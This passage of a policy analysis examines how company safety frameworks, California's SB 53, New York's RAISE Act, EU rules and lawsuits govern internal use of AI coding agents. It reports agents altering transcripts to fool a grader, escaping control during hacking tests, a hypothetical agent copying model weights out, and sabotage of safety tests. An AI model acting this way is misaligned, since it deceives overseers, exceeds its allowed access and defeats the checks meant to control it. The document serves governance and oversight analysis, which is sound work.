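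The companies may protect the agent's work much better than these minimum rules require. For example, Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it paused its riskier training environments on pre-release models for several weeks. The argument for writing such measures into the frameworks is that a company under commercial pressure can drop a practice more easily than a published commitment.

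### Which thresholds the companies have reached

Anthropic has declared that it has met its research-automation threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company says it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

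The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, says that Anthropic doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Anthropic's definition lets it count expected as well as observed progress, so the company can meet the threshold before any particular model does.

| Threshold | Latest known status |
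|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Applies to Mythos Preview and some earlier models; Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" in August |
| Anthropic, research automation | Declared met in November on the basis of expected models; Mythos 5.2 not judged to meet it |
| Google, research acceleration | Apparently not reached in October, when Google found no significant acceleration |
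| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | The framework names no model that has reached it |
| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | Astra scored below the level that would indicate it on a research-debugging test |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Reached by Astra |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers | Exploratory; the framework assigns no model to a tier |

Anthropic's declaration may not make external review mandatory. The policy requires such review for heavily redacted reports on a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If no current model has crossed it, Anthropic could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. However, its summary of plans for the threshold also includes Risk Reports "subject to external review", which supports reading the policy as making review mandatory. The trust could avoid this dispute by requesting a review.

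The declaration also came before some of the protections Anthropic had planned for this threshold were due. The target date for Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is 1 January 2027, more than seven weeks after the filing. A company with a gate would have to limit its agents until the monitoring was finished. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations.

Williams and Freund describe a possible benefit of this softer approach. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, and Anthropic has now made a declaration based on expectations alone. This is some evidence for the argument, though a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to warn investors. The public may get earlier warnings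 under the new policy, but those warnings lead to less action.

Anthropic has recently taken other steps voluntarily. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. If that access includes the relevant systems, they could notice a change in an agent's permissions long before it appeared in a Risk Report. Amodei describes the company's recent actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

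The same essay disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Only the training delay postpones the arrival of a more capable agent inside the company, and the release pause does not by itself stop Anthropic from giving its unreleased models more internal work.

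## What the law requires for internal use

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about risks from internal use. The Act leaves most of the framework's content to the developers.

### Which models SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, an online database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

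SB 53 covers unreleased models on the same terms as public ones, but it requires its most detailed public disclosures only at deployment. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't trigger these disclosures. By the time it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

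Giving even one outside company access to a model counts as deployment, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners' access to Claude Mythos Preview therefore probably counted as deployment, whether or not it was "public" under Anthropic's own policy.

### What a framework must cover

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, several of which apply directly to coding agents. It must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

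That review is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring approval before internal use. However, the law doesn't define "extensively", set a standard the model must meet, or let anyone outside the company refuse approval. If a company's framework requires only a brief review before an agent starts editing training code, a brief review is enough to comply.

None of the duties depends on whether a model can automate research. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model could do any of these things without being very good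 at AI research.

California's SB 53 therefore avoids the research-automation trigger that critics object to, but it lets each developer define its own capability thresholds. A developer could still decide to apply most of its safeguards only after a model reaches a research-automation threshold.

The "single incident" wording also fits sabotage badly. Suppose an agent corrupts a safety test, and a year later the company trusts a dangerous model because of the result. The company could argue that the sabotage and the eventual harm were separate incidents.

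The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the large-developer rules cover. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

If only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts as the company's framework under the law, OpenAI might not be penalized just for breaking the firmer rule on internal use in its Preparedness Framework. It could still be liable for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

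### What California hears about internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The duty covers models that a company never plans to release, which is an improvement on rules that start at release. But an agent could work for most of a quarter before the state received anything about it, and the law gives the office no power to make the company stop using the agent.

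Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident under the law.

| Incident | Further condition | Reportable if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or copies model weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury results | No |
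| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | Yes, for example after enormous property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes |

The rule on model weights is weak. If an agent copied its developer's best model to a criminal's computer, the theft alone would not require a report under that rule. The company would have to report it if the agent had also deceived its monitors in a sufficiently dangerous way, but copying the weights openly might not meet that condition.

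The July 2026 break-ins might not have been reportable either. Unless they caused injury or damage on a huge scale, only the deception category could apply. Some agents altered transcripts to fool a grader. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. But a grader isn't clearly part of a company's "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI could also dispute whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

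### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments bring the act closer to SB 53, with the same revenue and computing thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, which does not involve research automation.

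New York's law will require large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, including how they govern internal use and secure unreleased weights. California's SB 53 requires them to describe only their "approach", so New York's regulator may find it easier to challenge a vague framework. As in California, the transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, 12 days less than California allows. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large developers will file disclosure statements with the state every two years and pay for the office. The department may consider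 additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for figures on agents' access without a new law. However, a reporting rule would not set conditions that developers must meet before using agents internally.

According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban was removed in negotiations with Hochul, and an earlier amendment had dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors.

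The idea of due care remains only as a statement of intent. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, and SB 53 includes almost the same sentence. Neither state made this a general duty.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. The safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The chapter lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess, and its duties apply whether or not a model can automate research.

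A company that signs the chapter agrees to go ahead with developing, selling or using a covered model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. This condition is stronger than anything in SB 53, but the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The chapter expects companies to manage risk during development too, so it can apply to a model that a company is using internally while preparing it for sale. It is much less clear whether the chapter applies to a model the company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the Act's duties depend on the European market. California's quarterly summaries cover both kinds of model.

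Under the Code, companies give their model reports to the EU's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this kind of disclosure to regulators with the transparency reports that SB 53 requires companies to publish. For internal use, there is little difference, because California's summaries are also confidential.

### California's auditing laws

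On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate organisations with the expertise to verify AI systems' risks. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, who must be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

These laws could make outside reviews of internal agents more trustworthy. An auditor with access to a company's systems, rather than just a summary written by the company, could check which credentials its agents hold and plant faults to test its monitoring. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations. Companies may also gain little from the audits if they choose a narrow scope, such as one that covers research automation but not sabotage.

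### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-ins and other incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other laws, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

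The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, removed safeguards while doing so, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and failing to follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

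NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that that figure is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and than outside researchers had found. It is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control, because the 80 cases might include minor ones, such as an agent posting results on the wrong website.

The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing some incidents. If the attorney general had to investigate to learn about these cases, SB 53's incident reports probably didn't cover them fully. This is most likely because most of the cases didn't meet the law's narrow definition of an incident, though OpenAI may also have failed to report some that did.

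OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so, and that it takes misalignment seriously (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Similar incidents at other companies don't answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents.

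In another case from November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups cite reports of other attacks and losses of control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Both suits ask a court to order the companies to change their conduct. If the state wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53. But a lawsuit like this is a slow substitute for a rule that applies before an agent gets access. The state sued four months after the attack, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

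### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could eventually replace some of these state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is still before Congress. Major AI companies have signed a White House agreement to develop AI responsibly, but NPR points out that it isn't binding.

Representative Greg Casar wants Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, which would again make research automation the trigger for regulation. How much internal use the ban would affect depends on how it defines the term. A ban on fully automated AI research might not affect today's coding agents, but a ban on AI that helps design, train and debug its successors would prohibit much of what leading companies already do. Neither version would directly address an agent that breaks into other systems during a hacking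 test.

### What regulators see that the public does not

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries and the incident reports, and both are exempt from public records requests. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the reports on internal use. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years.

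Even with confidential access, the office may still know less than one would expect. SB 53 entitles it to a summary of the assessment but not the assessment itself, and gives it no power to inspect a company's logs. If a less forthcoming developer submits a brief summary, the office could learn less about that developer's agents than any reader can learn about Anthropic's from its long public Risk Reports.

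Employees can fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. SB 53 might not protect an ordinary engineer who notices an agent misusing its credentials, but California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of violations.

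From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Its incident form must record whether internal use was involved, but the law doesn't require the annual report to include that breakdown or cover the quarterly summaries.
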